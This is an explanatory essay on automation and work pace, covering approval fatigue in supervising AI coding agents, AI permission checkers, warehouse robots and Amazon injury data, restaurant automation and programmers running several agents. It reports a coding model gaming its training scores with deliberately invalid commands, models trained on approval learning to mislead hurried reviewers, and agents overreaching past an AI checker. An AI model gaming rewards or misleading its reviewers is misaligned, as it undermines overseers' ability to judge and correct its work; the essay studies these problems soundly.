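Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their first point is that an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and the person overseeing it is usually also doing their own work. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and after enough harmless requests the user stops paying attention, which is called approval fatigue.

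A user with automation bias reads a command and wrongly trusts it. A clearer explanation might help that user, but not one with approval fatigue, who has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, and that overloaded people fall back on quick rules. Some treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and some experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

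Researchers had seen similar behaviour with older software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites findings that few people read the permission screens when they install an app. It adds that an agent's request may not contain enough information for even a careful reader to judge the action.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a more informative test, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain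 the whole drop, because testers who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start.

Users report similar behaviour themselves. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

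Someone who approves requests without reading them soon loses situation awareness, which means knowing what the agent has done, what it is doing and why. People who hand their tasks to an agent also get less practice, and newcomers may never learn enough to recognise a bad result. Requests then become harder to judge, and relying on the agent becomes more tempting. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". However, their evidence for each step comes from separate studies of different people, and they don't follow one group of workers through the whole sequence.

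Approval prompts are also only part of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards. A developer who sets strict limits and then approves the prompts with little scrutiny may have more control than those approvals suggest.

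### When there is four times as much to review

An invented example shows how volume alone can weaken checking. A reviewer has 300 minutes a day to check changes to her company's software. She used to receive 10 changes a day, but coding agents have raised the number to 40:

- **Before:** 300 ÷ 10 = 30 minutes per change
- **After:** 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes per change

Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. She used to have time to spare, but 40 proper checks would now take more than 13 hours. She will miss more errors whether she checks 15 changes properly and lets the other 25 through or takes a quick look at all 40.

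She may start rushing reviews because she is short of time and then keep doing it out of habit. If the company went back to 10 changes a day and she returned to 30-minute reviews, she had only been in a hurry. She would have adapted if she kept taking 7.5 minutes because that now felt like a normal review. This could happen without an employer exploiting her, for example if she owned the company.

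### When tired approvals train the next model

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, and companies also evaluate agents by how users respond to them. Mitchell and colleagues fear that this could turn poor oversight into a training signal:

1. A tired reviewer approves a change because the agent's explanation sounds confident.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next model to produce similar outputs.
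3. The next model writes smoother summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim.
4. The reviewer checks even less, so her approvals become a worse guide to quality.

This would be the most literal form of the reversal, because the model's outputs change the reviewer's judgement and the developer then fits the next model to that changed judgement. A Domino's driver who changes how he drives still has to meet a threshold that people chose, but in the feedback loop the standard moves without anyone deciding where it should go. The employer could also lose, by paying for software that gets better at getting reviewers' approval than at doing its job.

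Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and argue for it without measuring it. Parts of it exist. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version about every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, and thus avoided a bad score. Cursor's engineers then corrected the scoring.

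Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is reasonable if the users are alert, but tired users would complain less, which would make the model look better. In one comparison, a new version of Composer reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Tiredness alone can't easily explain this, since the company compared two versions in use over the same period. But the new version could have written either better code or merely more convincing code, and either could have reduced complaints.

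Not every workplace feeds such a loop. In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train models on the suggestions that individual users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify, unless those users opt out. It excluded business and enterprise accounts, which many employers use.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

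After the model's training, people's approval rate for its outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more correct. In one version of the question task, reviewers accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The acceptance rate for faulty programs rose by about 18 points. The trained model produced some programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the reviewers wrote, and its code was harder to read.

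This supports the second and third steps of the loop, and Anthropic's test gives some support to the idea that reviewers tire. Neither study shows the whole loop. Wen and colleagues didn't train a further model on their reviewers' mistaken approvals, or follow reviewers for months to see whether they became less careful. People with no time limit made the judgements behind one of their reward signals, so training on careful judgements can still produce a model that misleads hurried reviewers. Tiredness therefore isn't necessary for the problem, though it could make it worse.

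Developers could weaken the loop by training on something other than approval, such as feedback from another AI system. Mitchell and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because people would then have less chance to correct the model.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want to slow reviewers down at important moments. A reviewer might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. They cite experimental work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that this kind of deliberate friction can reduce overreliance on AI, though users may not like it.

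They also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. They cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. That is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but the experiment lasted only a few sessions, so its results may not carry over to months of work with a coding agent.

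Regular unaided practice is meant to preserve skill as well as attention. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them use a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators may have welcomed this, since at one plant she knew of, they would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Mitchell and colleagues recommend practice without AI for the same reason, but they don't say how much is enough.

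A deployer can track review time against approval rates. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. But better work would produce the same figures, so they are only a reason to investigate. Measuring people this closely is also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers who know the company is timing them can inflate their review times by leaving a change open on the screen without reading it.

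Planting errors is a more direct test. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially made it fail more often, but a deployer could reduce that risk by telling reviewers about the planted errors afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also suggest establishing the right answers to past cases with plenty of time, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

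Reid and colleagues also propose limiting how much each person reviews. If the work exceeds the limit, the deployer has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. With a limit of 15 changes a day, the reviewer in the invented example would get her 20 minutes for each. Her company would also lose some of the speed it wanted from coding agents, which makes this one of the harder remedies to persuade companies to adopt.

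Several of the other proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* are new and untested. One is to check whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which would help show whether the feedback loop is real.

### Whether better agents need less checking

Some critics expect people to learn to handle agents, as they learned to use search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The behaviour of experienced users partly supports the critics. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users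 give it more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Experienced users may have found a better use for their attention than approving every step.

Other critics think better tools would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. Better questions would probably help, though. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the prompts didn't make clear what a command would do. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people seem willing to object when the question is worth asking.

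A more serious objection is that agents will need less human checking as they improve. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment can remove the need for oversight, and that laws and safety frameworks still require it. But a legal duty to provide oversight doesn't show that oversight does any good. Their reply also deals mainly with the claim that oversight will become unnecessary. A critic could make the weaker claim that an agent with half the errors needs less checking, and calibrated trust seems to require reducing it.

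Whether this is safe depends on how many faulty changes the agents make and what share of them the reviewer catches. In the invented example, suppose that there used to be 10 changes a day, one in ten was faulty, and the reviewer caught 80% of the faults. One fault then got through every five days on average. Now suppose that the agents make 40 changes a day and only one in 20 is faulty, but that with 7.5 minutes for each change she catches just 40% of the faults. She misses an average of 1.2 of the two faults each day, so six get through every five days, although the fault rate has halved. If the agents' fault rate fell below about 0.8%, fewer faults would get through than before, even if she still caught only 40% of them.

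So better agents can make up for weaker checking, but only if they are much better and the company knows it. The company can't learn this from approval rates, so Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case when they insist on measuring the quality of oversight separately. As faults become rarer, reviewers also face the problem Bainbridge described, of watching for something that almost never happens.

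### Whether AI can do the monitoring

If people are poor at repetitive checking, another AI system could do it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks and mention "guardian agents" that would alert people to lapses in oversight. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI checker decides whether to allow or block potentially risky actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one.

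The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, compared with 13.6% for the human testers, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve actions themselves allowed 40.3% of those that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, and refused about 60%. The tasks were different, but people clearly don't always do as badly as they did in Anthropic's test.

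The AI checker also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

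This evidence is a good reason to stop asking people to approve hundreds of routine commands, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' own advice to save human attention for decisions that need it. But the evidence doesn't show that AI can take over the rest of oversight. A checker that blocks destructive commands may not detect that an agent has built the wrong feature. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator may make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates.

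Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm fails, and the same question applies to the AI checker. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may have spent hours on something else, and has to judge the cases that the two AI systems couldn't settle. A summary of the session would help, but it would probably also be written by an AI system.

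## Who sets the pace in warehouses and kitchens

Some warehouse workers have less time for each item than the 29 seconds the radiologist in the invented example has for each X-ray. Amazon's warehouses are the best documented. In 2012 the company paid $775 million for Kiva, a maker of low, wheeled robots that carry shelves, and it has now deployed more than a million robots of all kinds, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

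Most of the research concerns the shelf-carrying robots, which predate today's AI. They follow routes that software calculates, and they can't pick up individual items. The research is still useful evidence because an employer has to decide how fast people should work beside any machine, however capable it is.

### How the shelves come to the worker

In an older warehouse, a picker walks the aisles, finds the items that customers have ordered and takes them off the shelves. Anway, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, reports that workers in Amazon's warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete. In a robotic warehouse the picker stays at a station:

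1. Software chooses a shelf that holds the item. A robot slides underneath, lifts the shelf and carries it to the station.
2. The picker takes the item, scans it and puts it in a box.
3. The robot carries the shelf away, and another robot brings the next one.
4. A timer runs from one scan to the next. If the gap is too long, the system logs it as "time off task", and managers can discipline the worker.

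Workers called stowers fill the shelves with new stock. Anway describes one stower, Candace Dixon, who had to place an item every 11 seconds, squatting for the heavy ones and climbing a stepladder for the top of the rack. After nearly 100,000 items in two months, she had bulging discs and chronic pain and could barely climb stairs.

Dividing the 3,600 seconds in an hour by the hourly target gives the time for each item:

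- **100 items an hour:** 36 seconds each
- **300 items an hour:** 12 seconds each
- **400 items an hour:** 9 seconds each

Anway cites *New York Times* reporting that robots raised the average worker's target from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400.

A warehouse picker can reach a higher rate without moving her hands any faster. Suppose that at 100 items an hour she spends 24 seconds walking to each item and 12 seconds finding, scanning and packing it. If robots remove all the walking, she can handle 300 items an hour. But she now reaches, twists or bends every 12 seconds instead of every 36. Walking was tiring, but it also rested her back and shoulders between items.

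The robots save her 24 seconds per item, and her employer decides how to use that time. A target of 200 items an hour would double her output and still leave her six seconds of rest after each item, while a target of 300 would leave her none.

### Robots set a maximum and targets set a minimum

At a retailer that *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) calls Sigma, workers start and stop the robots themselves but have to wait for a robot before they can begin the next task. They can work more slowly than the robots deliver, but no faster. Dixon similarly pressed a button to send each full rack away, so the robot would have waited if she had taken 30 seconds over an item. She had to keep to 11 seconds because Amazon would write her up if she missed the target, and fire her if she didn't improve.

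Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of RightHand Robotics, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure came from customers' demand for fast delivery, and that a robotic warehouse was not like the production line in *I Love Lucy*. Jentoft sells robots, so he has a reason to say this. But a person also sets the speed in that 1952 episode. Lucy and her friend can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt brings them, so they hide the extra ones in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees an empty belt, concludes that they are keeping up and orders the belt sped up.

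Amazon can time its workers without robots. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon workers, cites earlier research on warehouses that used data from workers' handheld devices to judge them against fixed productivity metrics. Robots make the timing harder for workers to dispute, because a picker at a station where robots bring the items has fewer innocent explanations for a delay than a picker on foot, who may have had a long walk.

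Amazon has denied having quotas, but *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, says the denial is false. It describes requirements covering tasks per hour, time per task and idle time. The disagreement may be partly about what the word "quota" means. *Primed for Pain* (2021), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four American unions, quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said that fewer than 5% of employees, on average, might receive coaching because their performance was an extreme outlier.

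A standard of that kind can rise without any manager raising it. If managers coach the slowest 5% of pickers, those pickers speed up to avoid it, and those just ahead of them become the slowest. Each worker who adapts by speeding up makes it harder for the others to avoid coaching.

Amazon can also make robots adapt to people. Fortune (2019) describes a worker whose job was to enter the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen items. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change course. Amazon had an obvious reason to build the belt, since a robot might otherwise hit her. Sending shelves more slowly to a tired picker would probably be no harder technically, but it would reduce output.

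### The same robots without a higher target

Kowalski's study helps separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the target. Sigma uses robots in about a third of its warehouses, conveyor belts in another third and hand-pulled carts in the rest. Some of the robots bring shelves to a standing worker, as Amazon's do, and others travel alongside the picker. Kowalski surveyed workers at 16 sites in 2022 and 2023 and analysed 1,506 responses. The company, products and jobs were the same everywhere, so the main difference between the sites was the technology.

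Workers at Sigma's robotic sites didn't face significantly higher productivity standards than workers at its cart sites, and they weren't significantly more productive. They reported similar physical demands. Robots therefore don't automatically bring a faster pace, and if Amazon's targets tripled when robots began moving the shelves, that was Amazon's decision.

Sigma's workers at robotic sites still reported less say over their work, less variety, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and more worry about their jobs than workers at cart sites did. They were also less satisfied and more inclined to leave. Cart workers choose their own route and find ways to chat on the floor, while workers at robot stations are confined to a few feet of space. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said that pickers needed about an hour to learn to work with the robots and several weeks to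 learn the older methods, which presumably makes workers at robotic sites easier to replace.

Conditions at the conveyor sites were about as bad as at the robot sites, so Kowalski concludes that the robots continue an old kind of industrial control rather than starting a new one. Workers who stood in place while robots brought them shelves reported higher physical demands, less support and more alienation than pickers whose robots travelled with them.

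The study covers one company, and Kowalski warns that it shows correlations rather than causes. Sigma's senior managers chose which sites got robots, and 42% to 48% of workers, depending on the technology, didn't respond to the survey. But Kowalski found little sign that Sigma had put robots where jobs were already worse.

### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. The data covered more than 140 warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper.

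Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, are those that cause someone to miss work. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, published by Greenwood's own university, George Mason, says that non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. These often lead to lighter duties but not time off.

Both results are consistent with how robots change the work. Robots take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, so workers have fewer chances to fall or drop something on themselves. The remaining tasks are less varied and repeat more quickly. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace.

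The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays. This also suggests that the robots alone aren't responsible, since a warehouse has much the same robots in a busy week as in a quiet one, but more to ship. The Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) calls Prime Day a major cause of injuries, and the Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injury levels rose by as much as 59% during busy periods in 2023. But warehouses also take on extra staff and run longer hours at those times, so some of the rise would happen even if each hour of work were no more dangerous.

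Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than working at an older site, but they described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate at sites without robots. Some were burnt out, and others said they would "zone out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, but the pick rates roughly match the *New York Times* figures.

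The posts make it hard to call the robots simply good or bad for workers. Doctorow asks who chose the arrangement, and here Amazon did. But some of the people working under it prefer it to the job they had before, and others have sore backs from it.

### Why other reports find more serious injuries

*Primed for Pain* seems to contradict the study. In 2019, workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses for small and medium-sized goods had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 5.1 at similar warehouses without robots. The robotic sites also had higher rates in 2017, 2018 and 2020. Journalists at *Reveal* had reached a similar conclusion from Amazon's internal records, and their main finding is the title of Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020).

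The reports define a serious injury differently:

| What happens to the injured worker | Burtch and colleagues | Strategic Organizing Center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses work | Severe | Serious |
| Moves to lighter duties | Non-severe | Serious |

*Reveal* also counted injuries that led to restricted duties as serious, according to the copy of its investigation in the AI Incident Database. So a picker who strains her shoulder and spends three weeks on light duty has a non-severe injury in the academic study and a serious one in the other two. Robots could easily reduce the injuries that keep people at home while increasing the total that the unions call serious.

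This explains only part of the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Across all Amazon's American warehouses in 2019, there were 5.1 injuries per 100 workers that led to missed work and 2.7 that led to light duty:

- **Missed work, reduced by 40%:** 5.1 × 0.6 = 3.1
- **Light duty, increased by 77%:** 2.7 × 1.77 = 4.8

The total would rise only from 7.8 to 7.9, whereas the unions found a rate 54% higher at robotic sites. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the unions compared the sites. They used raw injury rates from 46 robotic sites and 20 others, without adjusting for how busy the sites were or how experienced their workers were. They also left out 34 sites because they couldn't tell whether these had robots.

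Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on the employer. Someone with a strained back misses work unless the company finds her a job she can do sitting down. Amazon introduced a "temporary light duty" programme during the years that Burtch and colleagues studied. Between 2018 and 2020, its rate of light-duty injuries more than doubled, from 1.4 to 3.3 per 100 workers, while its rate of injuries causing missed work fell from 5.5 to 2.6. Some of the light-duty injuries may have been just as bad as those that had previously caused missed work. If robotic sites offered light duty more often than other sites, part of their 40% advantage could come from this policy rather than the robots.

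Amazon disputed *Reveal*'s definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time it gives workers inflated the figures. That could be true, but if so, a fall in missed days isn't good evidence of safer work either.

### When Amazon relaxed its targets

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped giving warehouse workers feedback on their speed and stopped disciplining them for being slow. It brought back a revised version of the policy in October. The robots stayed in the warehouses throughout, so this is about the closest the evidence comes to testing the effect of the speed target alone.

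The injury rate in Amazon's warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020, after rising in each of the two previous years. The gap between robotic sites and others narrowed too. The total injury rate at robotic sites was still 14% higher, which suggests that the targets weren't the whole problem. (The 54% gap in 2019 was for serious injuries only, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading.)

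Amazon made many other changes in 2020, including introducing social distancing, offering unlimited unpaid leave until May and greatly expanding its workforce. Its own researchers tried to work out which changes had mattered, in an internal study called Project Soteria. They found that the extra time off and the pause in discipline had both reduced the risk of injury, according to Silicon UK's *US Senate Criticises Amazon Over Warehouse Safety*. They asked Amazon to make both policies permanent, but its leaders refused. The Senate committee says that Amazon then asked another internal team to examine the findings, and that this team blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty".

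Another internal study, Project Elderwand, tried to find a safe limit for pickers. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports that the study put the limit at 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, beyond which the risk of lower-back injury increased. That averages 194 movements an hour. If each item takes one movement, a picker working at 300 items an hour would reach the limit after about six and a half hours.

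Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* adds that the study concerned workers who take items from robotic storage units, and that their risk of back injury rose with the number of items they picked. This is more useful than a comparison between robotic and other warehouses because it compares workers who all used the robots but picked different numbers of items.

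Amazon never enforced the limit. According to the Senate report, documents show that Amazon was worried about the effect on "customer experience". Amazon told the committee that it had made no changes for "technical reasons" involving a pilot programme, and later said the study had shown that the proposed intervention was ineffective. But the pilot tested short extra breaks, which could fail to prevent injuries even if a cap on the number of items would work.

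The Senate report has weaknesses as evidence. Sanders has long criticised Amazon, and the committee relied heavily on workers who came forward with complaints. It interviewed 135 people, while Amazon gave it only 285 documents in 18 months. But Amazon's own researchers carried out the internal studies, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of working fast.

### Amazon's reply and the latest figures

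Amazon calls the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and says the committee twisted information to support a false narrative. It also says robots make its warehouses safer. According to its own 2022 data, robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) and of injuries that caused missed work.

The result for missed work agrees with Burtch and colleagues, but the result for recordable injuries conflicts with the union figures for earlier years. Conditions may have improved by 2022. The result also depends heavily on which sites count as "non-robotic". The small depots that load delivery vans have no shelf-carrying robots, and in 2020 their injury rate was 51% higher than that of the large warehouses. Including them would make the robots look safer than a comparison of similar warehouses would.

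In its newest figures, Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 14% in 2025 and by 43% between 2019 and 2025. Injuries that caused missed work fell by 70% over the same six years. This larger fall could mean that Amazon moved more injured people to light duty, or that injuries became milder. Starting from 2019 also makes the improvement look larger, because that was the worst year for Amazon's American warehouses in the union data for 2017 to 2020.

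Even if Amazon's safety record is improving, its rate of serious injuries in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouse companies, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025, but in 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal. About 38% of its American workers were at sites where the injury rate had risen since 2023.

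Comparing Amazon's injury rate with the industry average can hide much of the gap between Amazon and other companies, because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that it raises the average. The Senate committee found that Amazon's rate in 2023 was just over 30% above the warehouse average but nearly twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. The Nation (2024) reports a wider gap for light-duty injuries, with 5.1 per 100 workers at Amazon and 1.6 in the rest of the industry. An Amazon representative replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report injuries under different codes.

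None of these figures measures pace directly. An injury rate can fall because people work more slowly, or because of better workstations, different staff or new machines. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks items from the highest and lowest shelves, which spares workers some bending and climbing. In 2025 Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that directs its robots. Amazon says the model cuts their travel time by 10%. Faster robots raise the maximum pace at a station. Whether workers must then speed up depends on their targets, which some American states now regulate.

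Amazon's 2025 figures cover the whole company, so they can't show whether the 77% difference has grown or shrunk as the robots have improved. To find out, researchers would need each site's injuries and hourly targets from before and after a new robot arrived, which Amazon has.

### Cooking robots

Evidence from restaurants is much thinner. Federal rules exempt most American restaurants from keeping routine injury logs, so researchers can't easily repeat the Amazon comparison there. Most figures on speed and savings come from companies that make or buy the machines.

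In 2018, a burger restaurant in Pasadena, California, installed Flippy, a robot arm from Miso Robotics that turned burgers on a grill. The restaurant took it out of service within days because the staff needed more training to keep up with it. The chief technology officer of the restaurant's parent company said that cooks normally coordinate by talking, but with Flippy they had to plan their movements around the robot's schedule. The robot later went back into service. The company's decision to train the staff fits the objection that employers will usually change whichever side is cheaper to change.

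Miso has since concentrated on frying, and the burger chain White Castle has used its robots to cook chips and other fried food. A frying robot protects staff from hot oil, and chips take as long to fry as they did before. But staff still have to supply the food, pack it and clean the machine, and they may have to work faster if the robot keeps more baskets going at once. Miso's published claims about its robots' speed don't cover how quickly the person packing the chips has to work.

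The salad chain Sweetgreen has gone further with its Infinite Kitchen, which drops measured ingredients into bowls as they move along a line. Employees prepare the ingredients, fill the dispensers and finish the bowls by hand. Sweetgreen says the machine can make up to 500 bowls an hour. At that speed, one person finishing the bowls would have 7.2 seconds for each, while a picker with a target of 400 items an hour has 9 seconds per item. Sweetgreen can avoid this by putting more people at the end of the line, and few restaurants need 500 bowls an hour for long. In November 2025, Sweetgreen agreed to sell the business that makes the machine for about $186 million, but kept the right to use the machine.

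### Drive-through orders and queues

AI that takes orders at drive-throughs has a worse record. In 2024 McDonald's ended a test of IBM's system in more than 100 restaurants, after customers posted videos of absurd orders, including one for hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets. McDonald's said it still expected to use AI ordering in the future.

Taco Bell had put a similar system in more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025. That month, a video spread of a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water. Dane Mathews, the company's chief digital and technology officer, said it was reconsidering where to use the system and that people might do better than the AI at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell planned to advise each restaurant on when to use the AI and when to monitor it and step in.

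The person wearing the headset now listens to the AI take the order while doing other work, and has to notice when it makes a mistake. Taco Bell's response did concede that staff might do better than the machine at the busiest times. But the complaints that became public came from customers, and nothing Mathews said suggests that the crew's workload prompted the change.

Some of the labour may also move out of the restaurant. Presto Automation, which supplied voice ordering to several American chains, disclosed in 2023 that workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. A restaurant that measured only its own staff would have concluded that the AI did nearly all the work. Ekbia and Nardi's term heteromation fits here because Presto sold automation that depended on people the customer never saw.

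Other restaurant systems evaluate staff without doing any of their work. Employees may change how they speak when they wear Burger King's headsets, or how they move when the app times their walks to customers' cars, even though they have no robot to keep up with.

Software that sequences orders affects pace less visibly. In 2025 Starbucks introduced Smart Queue, which decides the order in which baristas make drinks for the café, the drive-through and customers who order on their phones. Previously, baristas mostly made drinks in the order the requests arrived. Starbucks reported shorter waits in its trials, which is plausible because a drink for someone arriving in ten minutes can wait while the barista serves the person at the counter. Its figures on waiting times don't show whether baristas have to make more drinks an hour, or whether they can change the sequence when it makes no sense.

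Starbucks is also the clearest example of a restaurant company changing course. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the company had been wrong to cut staff in the hope that new equipment would make up for them. Starbucks slowed the rollout of the equipment and said it would spend more than $500 million on additional staff hours, to improve service and win back customers after a fall in sales. Baristas benefited because their overload had meant long queues for customers. Amazon's customers have no similar reason to complain, because a picker who strains her back to meet a target still gets the parcel out on time.

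## Who sets the pace in software teams

A programmer with a coding agent works a little like a warehouse picker at a robot station. In both jobs, a machine does the part that used to take most of the time, and the person waits for it, checks what it delivers and sends it off again. But programmers often decide for themselves how many agents to run.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Engineers still have to approve that code. Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

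### From writing code to running agents

With an agent, a typical task has four steps:

1. The programmer specifies what to build, which parts of the software to leave alone and how to tell whether the result works.
2. The agent reads the existing code, writes a change and tests it.
3. If the agent stops to ask a question, the programmer answers it.
4. The programmer reviews the result and either sends it back or submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before the project accepts it.

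The second step leaves the programmer with spare time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly use that time to start more agents. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and one had spread small jobs across 20. Another participant recalled a well-known cartoon about programmers who slack off while their code compiles. With five or six agents asking questions, the participant said, "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again".

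A simple example shows why. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the programmer's attention:

- **One agent:** the programmer is busy for 5 minutes in every 25
- **Three agents:** 15 minutes in every 25
- **Five agents:** all 25 minutes

With a sixth agent, at least one would always be waiting for the programmer. A programmer with enough agents limits how fast the work goes, whereas the warehouse workers at Sigma could go only as fast as the robots came.

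Long and colleagues also built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need help. In short exercises, 16 developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the dashboard, supervised about one more agent at their busiest, and found the agents easier to track. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

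Long and colleagues sought heavy users, and half of the 14 people they interviewed were doctoral interns, so most programmers may not work like this yet.

### Longer days that nobody ordered

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas business school at Berkeley, studied a workplace where people took on more work without being told to. Their article appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. According to heise online's *Study*, from April to December 2025 they followed an American technology company with about 200 employees, which provided AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Ye was regularly on site, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews across the company.

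People worked faster, and Ye described three other changes in an interview with Laura Counts for the school. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several things going at once, for example by leaving an agent running during a meeting. According to heise online, typing to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, which made it easier to do at odd hours.

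Ye was most surprised that people described the same work in two different ways. They spoke of momentum and being able to do more when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

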